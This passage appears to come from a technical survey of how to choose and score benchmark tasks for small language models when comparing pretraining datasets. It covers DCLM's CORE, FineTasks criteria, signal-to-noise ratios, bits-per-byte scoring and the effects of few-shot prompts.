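| Language understanding | Language identification | multiple choice | 10 | 0.18 |
| Commonsense | COPA | multiple choice | 0 | 0.28 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | multiple choice | 10 | 0.08 |
| Commonsense | PIQA | multiple choice | 10 | 0.38 |
| Commonsense | OpenBookQA | multiple choice | 0 | 0.16 |
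| Symbolic | Dyck languages | language modelling | 10 | 0.14 |
| Symbolic | Newly defined operators | language modelling | 10 | 0.18 |
| Symbolic | Repeat-copy logic | language modelling | 10 | 0.03 |
| Symbolic | Computer-science algorithms | language modelling | 10 | 0.37 |
| Symbolic | LSAT logic puzzles | multiple choice | 3 | 0.13 |
| Reading | SQuAD | language modelling | 10 | 0.24 |
| Reading | CoQA | language modelling | 0 | 0.21 |
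| Reading | BoolQ | multiple choice | 10 | -0.52 |

Eleven entries are multiple choice, nine are language modelling and two are schema tasks. Fourteen include ten solved examples in the prompt, seven include none, and the LSAT puzzles include three.

HellaSwag appears twice in CORE, so it makes up 2/22 of the score, or about 9%. Fu and colleagues therefore describe CORE as 21 task families with 22 entries. The repetition adds little information about sampathchanda's model, whose two HellaSwag scores differ by 0.0003. It mainly doubles the weight of whatever helps a model choose the endings of everyday scenes.

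Li and colleagues briefly justify the selection by citing the tasks' "ability to provide a low variance signal of learning, even at small scales". They don't explain which models they used for the selection, how they measured variance or what cutoff they applied. Another team can therefore run the 22 tasks but can't repeat the selection or tell how close a rejected task came to being included.

Besides low variance, a core task needs scores that differ between better and worse models, because a large multiple-choice test has low variance even when every model guesses. Some CORE tasks barely meet this requirement at half a billion parameters. On Winogrande's 1,267 questions, a guessing model's centred score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.028, so the 0.05 in the table is less than two standard deviations above chance. The score on repeat-copy logic comes from a single correct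 answer. Applied strictly, the argument for a core would exclude a few of CORE's own tasks at this size.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

A developer who picks a dataset using small models usually intends to train a larger one on it. Li and colleagues tested whether the results carry over by applying ten methods of preparing training data at several model sizes and comparing the scores with those at 7 billion parameters:

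| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU hours per run | Correlation with 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 |
| 1B | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 |
| 3B | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | |

The correlation is Pearson's r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. These figures come from the revised paper. The original gave 0.885 for 400M and 0.919 for 1B, and both sets are still in circulation.

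A developer could try about 140 datasets at the smallest scale with the resources needed for one run at the largest. But the correlations are based on only ten methods. If they are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.838 is compatible with a true value from about 0.44 to 0.96. For the 1B scale, the range is about 0.82 to 0.99, which is a much better basis for a decision. Datasets of similar quality can also swap ranks even when the correlation is high, because Pearson's r measures how well the points fit a line and does not directly measure their order.

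To check whether the ranking depends on how the models were trained, Li and colleagues also trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three datasets, under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. DCLM-Baseline came first on CORE every time, followed by RedPajama and then C4, although RedPajama's lead over C4 varied from 0.7 to 3.3 points. On EXTENDED, C4 and RedPajama changed places once, by 0.1 point. This suggests that CORE's ranking of clearly different datasets is fairly robust, but that the size of a small lead is not very informative.

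### Published criteria for early signal

Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models and datasets, gives a fuller account of task selection in its 2024 post *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*. For FineWeb, its English web dataset, it trained small models on different versions of the data and compared them on "early-signal" tasks, on which models do reasonably well after a few tens or hundreds of billions of training tokens. The team had no established list of such tasks for other languages, and the post describes how it built one, called FineTasks.

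The team trained 49 models of about 1.5 billion parameters in nine languages, most of them on 30 billion tokens, and tested them repeatedly on 185 tasks with no solved examples. The work took 73,000 GPU hours, partly because the team had to correct and rerun many tasks. It then applied four criteria:

- **Steady improvement.** The Spearman rank correlation between training step and score had to average at least 0.5. This measure is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than the one before.
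- **Low noise.** The team aimed for a signal-to-noise ratio above 20, based on how much scores varied between models trained with different random seeds.
- **Distance from chance.** The team subtracted the random baseline from the best score that any model achieved.
- **Consistent ranking.** The team ranked the models at each checkpoint and compared consecutive rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and -1 when one reverses the other. It ignored the first 15 billion tokens, where the order was extremely noisy.

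About half of the tasks survived, leaving 96. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report a later selection in *FineWeb2*, the paper on the finished multilingual dataset, that kept 84 of 197 tasks. They sorted the tasks into reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, and averaged scores by category. A core of steady tasks can therefore be grouped by ability, as the Gauntlet is. Choosing steady tasks conflicts with grouping by ability only where an ability has no steady task.

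Hugging Face found no usable reasoning task in Thai. It wanted at least one free-generation task in every language, so for Telugu it kept one that failed the criteria. Some tasks were reliable in one language but not in another, even when the translation method was the same. A translated Winograd set worked well in Russian but failed in French. XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, passed in six of seven languages but failed in Chinese until the team tried a fourth implementation, written by native speakers. Borrowing someone else's list is risky because a task's place in a core depends on the language and the exact implementation as well as on what the task tests.

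Other teams use similar criteria. MultiSynt, a dashboard that follows training runs in four languages, also filters tasks by how much their scores change with the wording of the prompt. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a suite for Finnish, reports results on each FineTasks criterion with five solved examples. Of the twelve tasks it lists in both formats, ten passed all four criteria in the cloze format and five in the letter format. Every listed task passed the distance-from-chance criterion, even a paraphrase task that failed the other three in both formats. This criterion may be too easy, because Hugging Face's definition uses the best score among several models, and the best score will usually be above chance even if all the models are guessing.

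The ranking criterion has a different limit, because two consecutive checkpoints share nearly all of their training. Agreement between them shows that the ranking is stable in the short term, but not that it will last. Hugging Face wants tasks that rank datasets after 30 billion tokens as they would after 300 billion, and it regards consistency at small scale as necessary but not sufficient for this. DCLM's comparison across model sizes is closer to the test a developer needs, but it requires training the large models as well.

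### A recent suite for Portuguese

A model can need a surprisingly large amount of training before a task becomes useful for evaluating it. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this for Portuguese in *Tucano 2 Cool*, while developing models with 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters. They had noticed in earlier work that scores on some Portuguese benchmarks hardly improved as their models were trained on more text. They therefore tested checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, a multilingual model trained on 11.5 trillion tokens, and recorded when each score first exceeded its baseline by 5 percentage points.

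They tested a widely used suite of nine free-generation tasks and a new suite that scores the probabilities of given answers. They drew on both to assemble an Easy Set for short training runs and a Hard Set for long ones. The table also includes two of the tasks they dropped.

| Set | Task | What it tests | Training tokens needed | Spearman correlation with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | CALAME | last word of a passage | by the first checkpoint | 0.62 |
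| Easy | LAMBADA | last word of a passage | by the first checkpoint | 0.58 |
| Easy | Global PIQA | everyday physical knowledge | 94 billion | 0.58 |
| Easy | HellaSwag | how an event continues | 94 billion | 0.94 |
| Easy | ARC-Challenge | school science | 188 billion | 0.93 |
| Hard | Belebele | reading comprehension | 660 billion | 0.95 |
| Hard | ENEM | Brazilian school-leaving exam | 755 billion | 0.88 |
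| Hard | BLUEX | Brazilian university entrance exams | 755 billion | 0.86 |
| Hard | MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 755 billion | 0.92 |
| Hard | OAB | Brazilian bar exam | 1,038 billion | 0.81 |
| Dropped | FaQuAD-NLI | whether one text follows from another | 94 billion | 0.03 |
| Dropped | TweetSentBR | sentiment of tweets | 188 billion | -0.08 |

A score well above chance is not enough reason to keep a task. On TweetSentBR, SmolLM3-3B was already 16 points above the baseline after 188 billion tokens, but its score had almost no relation to the amount of training across the whole run.

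The correlations average 0.88 in the Hard Set but only 0.73 in the Easy Set, probably because the model learned some of the easy tasks early and then had little left to gain, while its exam scores kept rising. Choosing tasks only by steady improvement over the full 11.5 trillion tokens would have favoured exams that are useless in a run of 100 billion. Developers need to measure steady improvement over the stretch of training in which they will make decisions.

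The token counts are also specific to SmolLM3-3B, because only a small part of its training text was Portuguese. Corrêa and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 46 billion tokens each to compare different kinds of Portuguese text. The model trained on a mix of educational web pages and synthetic text scored 34.4% on ARC-Challenge, more than SmolLM3-3B scored after 188 billion tokens. The model trained on non-educational web pages scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. So ARC-Challenge became informative much sooner than the table suggests, but only for some of the datasets they compared.

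The same experiment shows a weakness of very short lists. The mix of educational and synthetic text did at least as well as educational text alone on four of the five Easy Set tasks, but its average was lower, 37.5 against 39.3, because it scored 75% instead of 82% on Global PIQA. That task has two options, so centring doubles the 7-point deficit to 14 points, which lowers the five-task average by 2.8 points. The Global PIQA scores are all whole percentages, as they would be on a test of 100 questions, where the standard error of a single score is about 4 points. About seven questions therefore accounted for the mix's lower average. With 22 entries instead of five, the same deficit would have lowered the average by about 0.6 points, so a core should not be too small.

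### Circular selection and late abilities

It is somewhat circular to choose tasks because their scores rise smoothly and then treat a rise in those scores as proof of improvement. Databricks assumed that more training makes a better model and removed benchmarks that did not fit. If some ability really declined with training, this procedure would tend to remove the evidence. Databricks acknowledges that a benchmark might measure something that does not always improve with scale, in which case its decisions would be misguided. It also cautions that the experiment covered few model sizes and architectures.

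However, developers normally use a core to compare datasets or designs that have received the same amount of training, not to find out whether more training helps. Choosing tasks by how their scores respond to compute does not determine which dataset will win. The procedure does assume that a task that responds to more text will also respond to better text. DCLM-Baseline's large lead on CORE supports this assumption at 1.4 billion parameters. The assumption is less certain at 7 billion parameters, where Blakeney and colleagues found that the average score on four language tasks fell while maths, code and exam scores improved.

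Developers can reduce the circularity by adding criteria that do not rely on more training being better, such as variation between random seeds and consistency of ranking. A comparison with larger models is a stronger check. But DCLM's comparison, like Hugging Face's, tests whether a suite's results match its own later results. Neither shows that a high score on steady tasks predicts ability on the excluded tasks.

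That gap is the more serious objection, because some abilities appear late. Hugging Face deliberately excluded tasks that stay near the baseline for a long time, such as maths. CORE leaves out ordinary maths too. A developer who relies on such a core has no direct way to notice that a dataset contains too little maths.

DCLM illustrates this. Li and colleagues report that their models do less well on code and maths than on language understanding, which they attribute to the focus of DCLM's first version and not to any inherent limitation of the benchmark. When they doubled the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline from 138 to 276 billion tokens, CORE rose by 4.8 points, from 44.1 to 48.9. By subtraction, the score on the other 31 tasks rose by about 8.2 points, from 11.4 to 19.7. These tasks contributed about 70% of the gain in EXTENDED, compared with about an eighth of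 the difference between C4 and DCLM-Baseline at 1.4 billion parameters. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because one comes from a change in the amount of training and the other from a change of dataset. Still, a core that is adequate for a 1.4-billion-parameter model can miss much of what a larger one learns.

Defenders of a core can reply that including maths in the average would not have solved the problem at small scale. If two models both score 0 on word problems, the result gives no reason to prefer either dataset. Leaving the task out and saying so is better than suggesting that the average covers maths. The Portuguese suite keeps the exams in a separate set for longer runs. A developer with enough compute can also train larger models on the two or three best datasets before choosing one.

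This reply works for comparisons between small models. But developers often settle the training data before any model is good enough to be tested on maths, so they cannot use the core to decide whether to include mathematical text. For their longest run, Li and colleagues added collections of code and mathematical text "to ensure our trained model is broadly useful".

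## The case for measuring signal and noise and scoring by probability

A small model that gets every maths problem wrong still assigns some probability to the right answers, and training on a better dataset may raise that probability long before the model solves a problem. On the third view of a good suite, much of the difficulty of testing small models therefore comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, and less from the choice of tasks. Developers can also measure which tasks are useful at any model size and under any scoring rule, rather than relying on judgement.

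### Signal, noise and their ratio

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument most fully. A task's signal is how widely scores spread across models trained with similar amounts of compute. Its noise is how much one model's score varies across its last few checkpoints, the copies saved during training. The model hardly changes between these checkpoints, so most of the variation is unrelated to its quality.

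signal = (highest score - lowest score) / mean score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last checkpoints / their mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Dividing by the mean makes accuracy comparable with scores in other units. Heineman and colleagues calculated these quantities for 30 benchmarks of knowledge, maths and code, using 465 models. Their main experiments use models of up to about 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different text collections, or corpora.

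A more obvious way to measure noise is to train the same model several times, but that multiplies the compute needed. To test whether late checkpoints could replace repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of about 1 billion parameters. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training text. Tasks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for text order. But with only five checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, the noise estimate for most tasks was more than 20% off at least half the time.

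Two tasks with almost the same signal show why noise matters. These are the figures that Heineman and colleagues give for CommonsenseQA and MMLU in a test of how well 300-million-parameter models predict larger ones:

| Task | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.056 | 0.01 | 5.6 |
| MMLU | 0.054 | 0.004 | 13.5 |

Suppose the true scores of two models differ by a quarter of the full spread. That gap is 1.4 times the noise on CommonsenseQA and 3.4 times the noise on MMLU. Both models' scores are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of a single score. If the noise is normal, comparing one checkpoint from each model will give the wrong order about 16% of the time on CommonsenseQA and less than 1% of the time on MMLU. A developer who looked only at the spread would rate the two tasks equally useful.

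Some papers use the same name for a different formula. Corrêa and colleagues divide a model's mean score by its standard deviation, as does *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model. A model that scores 25% by guessing on a four-option task, with a standard deviation of half a point, gets a ratio of 50, even if every other model scores the same. Both papers therefore also check whether scores rise with training. Their ratios are not comparable with those of Heineman and colleagues, so a threshold set for one formula does not apply to the other.

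### How well the ratio predicts

A useful task should rank small models in the same order as their larger counterparts. Decision accuracy measures this as the share of corpus pairs for which the small and large models agree on which corpus is better. Guessing gives 50%. Kendall's tau equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information.

Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how models with about 1 billion parameters would rank. Across a set of multiple-choice tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy with an R² of 0.626. Neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. HellaSwag scores barely change between checkpoints, but models trained on the 25 corpora also get similar scores. ARC-Challenge scores differ more between corpora, but a single model's score ranged over 1.7 percentage points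 in its last 30 checkpoints.

The figure of 0.626 is probably slightly inflated, because Heineman and colleagues chose their measure of signal from more than 20 candidates by how well each predicted decision accuracy. The choice among the best candidates matters little. In that comparison, the range divided by the mean had an R² of 0.569, and the standard deviation divided by the mean had 0.566.

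They also tested whether noise alone, without signal, predicts scaling-law error, which is how far a forecast based on small models misses a large model's score. For a 13-billion-parameter target model, with noise measured over its last 30 checkpoints, the paper reports an R² of 0.426 across 30 tasks. A blog post by Heineman and colleagues, which uses the last 50 checkpoints, reports 0.471. Some correlation is expected, because no forecast can reliably come closer to a score than the score's own random variation. But noise leaves more than half of the variation in error unexplained, so a task with little noise can still be hard to forecast.

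The measurements raise doubts about some of CORE's tasks. For models of about 1 billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio was 21.0 on ARC-Easy and 11.8 on HellaSwag, but only 2.1 on OpenBookQA and 1.5 on BoolQ. BoolQ scores at 150 million parameters predicted the better corpus 48% of the time, no better than chance. DCLM uses different prompts, so its versions of these tasks may behave somewhat differently.

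A task's signal-to-noise ratio also changes with model size. Among models trained on 4 trillion tokens, the ratio on HellaSwag fell from 39.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to 23.9 at 7 billion, while on a set of 500 competition maths problems it rose from 0.9 to 4.5.

### Why probability can rise while accuracy stands still

Accuracy can miss much of a model's progress, as an invented test with two questions shows. Each question has a four-byte correct answer, such as "iron". The table follows one model through three checkpoints.

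| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: right answer | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Question 1: likeliest wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Question 2: right answer | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Question 2: likeliest wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean answer probability | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Bits per byte | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

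The model improves on both questions, but accuracy stays at 50% throughout because the right answer to Question 1 is not yet more probable than the top wrong answer, while the right answer to Question 2 already was. If the right answer to Question 1 rises to 0.21 at the next checkpoint and the top wrong answer falls to 0.20, accuracy will jump to 100%, even though the model will have improved less than in either of the previous two steps. A slight change in the probabilities could then bring accuracy back to 50%. Large tests smooth out such jumps, but not when a model is far from the point where the right answer becomes the most probable on nearly every question, as small models are in maths.

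The last row shows bits per byte, the score that Heineman and colleagues recommend. The software takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the correct answer and divides it by the answer's length in bytes. For Question 1 at the third checkpoint, this is 2.47 bits over four bytes, or 0.62. Lower is better. The score requires no wrong options, so it also works for tasks in which the model would normally write a solution or a program. For these tasks, the software measures how well the model predicts a correct one.

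### What each remedy gains

Heineman and colleagues tested three ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, and changing the score had the largest effect. The table compares each task's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte. The ratios are for models of about 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy measures how well the results of 150-million-parameter models predict the order of those larger models.

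| Task | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
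| Minerva MATH (maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. On CommonsenseQA, however, the ratio rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell by 3 points. BoolQ has one of the highest ratios in the table under bits per byte, yet it still ranks more than a third of the pairs wrongly. A high ratio means that a task separates small models clearly, but it doesn't guarantee that larger models will fall in the same order. Scaling-law error also rose sharply on two tasks with short written answers, from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy.

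Another remedy is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by their signal-to-noise ratios and added them one at a time, best first. The top 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Six subtasks of AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, beat the full set by 5 points. These gains may shrink on new models, because the researchers appear to have used the same models to choose the subjects and to measure the improvement.

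They suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio may also reveal badly made questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because we would expect an overlap of about seven by chance, and an overlap of ten or more would occur by chance about once in 13 tries. The evidence against judging a benchmark by its size is stronger. A sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions predicted which corpus was better more often than the full MMLU did, though MMLU has about 14 times as many questions.

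The remedy that takes the least compute is to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints, which requires more testing but no more training. When Heineman and colleagues averaged five checkpoints for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3% in bits per byte, and from 62% to 77% with the usual scores. Decision accuracy for single tasks hardly changed, and for MMLU it stayed at 89%. Averaging also helps developers who want to stop unpromising runs early, because at almost any point in training, an averaged score predicted the final order of the models better than a single checkpoint's score did.

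### Predicting the better training corpus

The 25 corpora come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of whether small models can be used to choose training data for bigger ones. They include well-known collections such as C4 and DCLM-Baseline, and versions that differ in filtering, mixing or the removal of duplicates. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination, making 1,050 models in total. At sizes below the largest, they stopped most of the repeat runs early to save compute. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter.

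To establish which corpora were better, they ranked the largest models by accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks, averaged over the three seeds. Averaging mattered because, for some corpora, scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of as much as 2 percentage points on most tasks. They then checked how well smaller models reproduced the ranking. Models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora in the right order.

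Training such a model takes about 2% of the compute of the largest one, by the usual estimate. A developer could therefore compare about 50 corpora with the compute of a single large run, but would rank about one pair in five incorrectly. Many of those errors probably involve corpora of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm, but decision accuracy gives them the same weight as serious mistakes.

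Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several model sizes and extrapolating it. In principle, this could detect a corpus that does worse than its rivals at small sizes but better at larger ones, which a ranking at one size cannot. None of the methods gave better decisions than ranking at one size for the same compute. For a developer with a fixed compute budget, this favours testing every corpus at one reasonably large size over spreading the budget across several sizes.

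The compute needed for prediction varied widely by task. ARC-Easy was predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used, while BoolQ was of almost no use until the largest models themselves were partly trained. Scoring by answer probability further reduced the compute needed. MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute, enough to train a model of roughly 10 million parameters on a billion tokens.

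The code and maths results also help in judging the gains from bits per byte. Heineman and colleagues' formula uses the same score for small and large models, so they seem to have checked small models' bits per byte against large models' bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues instead tested whether answer probability in small models predicts accuracy in large ones. For code it did, with decision accuracy rising from near chance to 80%. For GSM8K and Minerva MATH, decision accuracy stayed near chance, and it exceeded 80% only when they also ranked the large models by answer probability.

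So the impressive maths figures show that small models can predict which corpus will make solutions more probable in a larger model, but they don't show that small models can predict which corpus will make it solve more problems. The failure to predict accuracy may be due to the larger models, which have only 1 billion parameters and solve so few maths problems that their ranking by accuracy is largely noise. No small-scale score could predict that ranking. Settling the question would require models trained on the same corpora that are large enough to do the maths.

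### The competition on early-training evaluation

*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of a conference competition to design better tests for models early in training. The organisers, led by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, with a deep and a wide version of each, on 1 trillion tokens. Entrants could use checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens. The organisers hid the later checkpoints to discourage tests tailored to the public models.

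Each proposed test received a score with three parts:

score = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific content

Signal quality rewards scores that rise steadily and smoothly during training. Ranking consistency is the share of later checkpoints at which the deep and wide models keep the order they had between 100 and 200 billion tokens. Scientific content compares two models, one trained on science-rich text and the other on ordinary web pages, and rewards tests on which the first does better. Before the competition, the organisers scored some existing benchmarks, all by accuracy:

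| Benchmark | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, cloze format | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 72% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 66% |
| SciQ | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 63% |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 | 59% |
| GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 57% |

HellaSwag has nearly perfect signal quality, but its scores did not distinguish the science-trained model from the web-trained one. A developer who selected tasks by smoothness alone would have kept HellaSwag and concluded that the scientific text made no difference. SciQ has a different flaw. The correct answer appears word for word in the prompt for 82% of its questions.

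According to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by the organisers and winners, 12 teams made at least one valid submission. The three winning teams each took a different approach, although all used MMLU questions at some stage.

Team Morai replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones. It then kept the half of the questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most during training. The new metric alone scored 0.72, about the same as accuracy on the same questions. Adding the filter raised the result to 0.801, so most of the gain came from choosing questions. Choosing questions this way is circular, as is choosing whole tasks for their rising scores. The hidden checkpoints only partly protect against this because they came from later in the same training runs.

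Team Noor kept questions from the hard sciences and asked a language model to judge each of the others five times, accepting only those it approved every time. It also required an upward trend during training. Its score, the confidence margin, is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. The margin rose much more smoothly than accuracy and showed the gap between the two answers narrowing before the right one became more probable.

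Team Shaikespeare compared many datasets and got its best result, 0.76, from ordinary accuracy on SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions. It also tried scoring by the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. This method got a total of 0.63 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while accuracy got 0.75. The team concluded that probability scores alone do not reliably capture scientific ability and that features such as answer length can distort them.

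TII nevertheless concludes that confidence-based scores consistently did better than accuracy at detecting gradual progress. That conclusion is fair for Noor's margin, which accounts for the wrong answers, but not for Shaikespeare's score, which ignores them. The competition also gave only a tenth of the total to ranking models correctly, and a test that ordered the two versions at random would have earned half of that tenth. Its results are better evidence about smooth learning curves than about choosing between datasets.

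### Whether a more probable answer means a better model

The strongest reason to distrust answer probability is that a model can give the right answer a higher probability without getting better at choosing it. Suppose Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40, while Model B gives them 0.20 and 0.10. Model A scores higher on answer probability, but only Model B chooses the right answer.

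*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that, for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. These differences do not cancel out over a large test, because the result on each question depends on whether any single wrong answer has more probability than the right one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that listing the options in the prompt can lead a model to favour their exact wording, which raises the probability of all of them without helping the model find the correct one.

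A result from Magnusson and colleagues supports the objection. In small models, the combined probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted the better corpus about as well as the probability of the right answer did. The score therefore seems to reflect, at least partly, how familiar a model is with the subject and style of the questions. That is useful for choosing a corpus, since a model trained on more science will probably do better at science later. But the score could also unfairly favor a corpus full of text that looks like exam answers.

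For ranking corpora, subtracting the probability of wrong answers, as Morai and Noor did, largely gives up the benefit of scoring by probability. Magnusson and colleagues found that margin scores, which penalise wrong answers, behaved much like accuracy, and in small models they were worse than plain answer probability on five of the ten tasks. As models came within a tenfold increase in compute of the target size, accuracy and the margin scores tended to overtake answer probability, which sometimes became less reliable. Answer probability is therefore a useful substitute for accuracy while models are too weak to choose well, but developers should stop relying on it once models can.

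*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models, describes a suite built on this division. For experiments with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the developers compare datasets by bits per byte on an "easy" set of tasks. For larger models they return to the usual scores. They also used 23,000 scores from 70 models to group tasks that ranked the models similarly, then moved some tasks by hand so that each group had one format. Even with these changes, the method gives categories a firmer basis than deciding from a task's description whether it tests language or commonsense.

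### What happens when the text changes

Bits per byte also depends on the exact text that the model has to predict, because some wording is easier to predict. Dividing by bytes corrects for differences between tokenisers but not between texts.

In the invented test above, the model gave "iron" a probability of 0.18, or 0.62 bits per byte. Suppose someone changes the answer to "iron metal", and the model gives the added word a probability of 0.5. The full answer now has a probability of 0.09 and takes 3.47 bits. Dividing by its ten bytes gives 0.35 bits per byte, a much better score even though the model is the same and the full answer is less probable. Replacing the validation set, correcting its formatting or using a different solution to a maths problem can have the same kind of effect.

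Accuracy also changes when the questions change, but its chance level and maximum stay fixed. Bits per byte has no chance level to subtract, so it has no equivalent of centred accuracy. A plain average also gives more influence to tasks whose scores are more spread out, and that spread may only reflect the kind of text the tasks contain.

None of this affects DataDecide's comparisons, because every model predicts the same answers after the same prompts. But a new model's bits per byte can't be compared with a figure from an older version of the suite, so developers who want to update the text need to keep their earlier models and score them again.

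## How shot counts and question formats change the results

A table of results usually gives each model one score per task, but that score depends on how many solved examples the prompt contains, whether the prompt lists the answer options, and how the software calculates the score from the model's probabilities. Some developers fix one way of asking each question so that everyone's scores are comparable. Others ask in two ways and keep the better score, or count each way as a separate entry, as DCLM does with HellaSwag. The choice often changes the gaps between models, and sometimes their order.

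### What solved examples do for a base model

Solved examples show a base model that an answer should come next, how long it should be and what style it should have. They rarely supply the knowledge a question tests, since five solved quiz questions seldom contain the facts needed for a sixth. We therefore expect examples to help most on tasks where the question alone leaves the form of the answer unclear.

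GPT-3's scores broadly fit this expectation. With 175 billion parameters, it is far larger than the models considered here, but its developers tested it on many tasks with different numbers of examples. The first three rows below come from their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The last two come from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which compares a later model with GPT-3.

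| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (short factual answers) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (short factual answers) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz answers) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 60.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| HellaSwag (how an event continues) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

On BoolQ, the first example accounted for 16.2 of the 17 points gained. The Megatron-Turing report attributes such gains to the task's rigid one-word answers, a format that a model can learn only from examples. It found no such benefit on RACE-h, which consists of school reading tests, where the answers are already close to natural sentences. HellaSwag's endings are also ordinary continuations, and one example slightly lowered GPT-3's score. Scores on WebQuestions kept rising well beyond the first example, so one demonstration of the format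 was not enough.

Examples can also change how two models compare. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested a language model and a pruned copy with half its weights removed on questions requiring short written answers. Without examples, the full model led by 5.5 to 23.5 percentage points in five languages. With one example, the lead fell to between 1 and 7.5 points. In Swahili it fell from 23.5 to 5.5. Much of the gap without examples probably came from the pruned model's difficulty in working out how to answer, rather than from lost knowledge.

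Each example also takes up part of the context, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. An earlier version of the pruning experiment used five examples, but the prompts were too long in scripts that the tokeniser splits into many pieces, so the researchers switched to one. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, were also limited by context length when they tested models on GSM8K, the set of school maths word problems. Their models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters could read 2,048 tokens and received at most four examples. Their 3-billion-parameter models could read twice as much and received up to eight.

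### How many examples to give

The number of examples used for the same task varies widely. The Gauntlet and HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University, use none for HellaSwag. OLMES uses five, while Fu and colleagues and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, use ten. The leaderboard uses 25 examples for ARC-Challenge, where DCLM uses ten, and five for Winogrande, where DCLM uses none.

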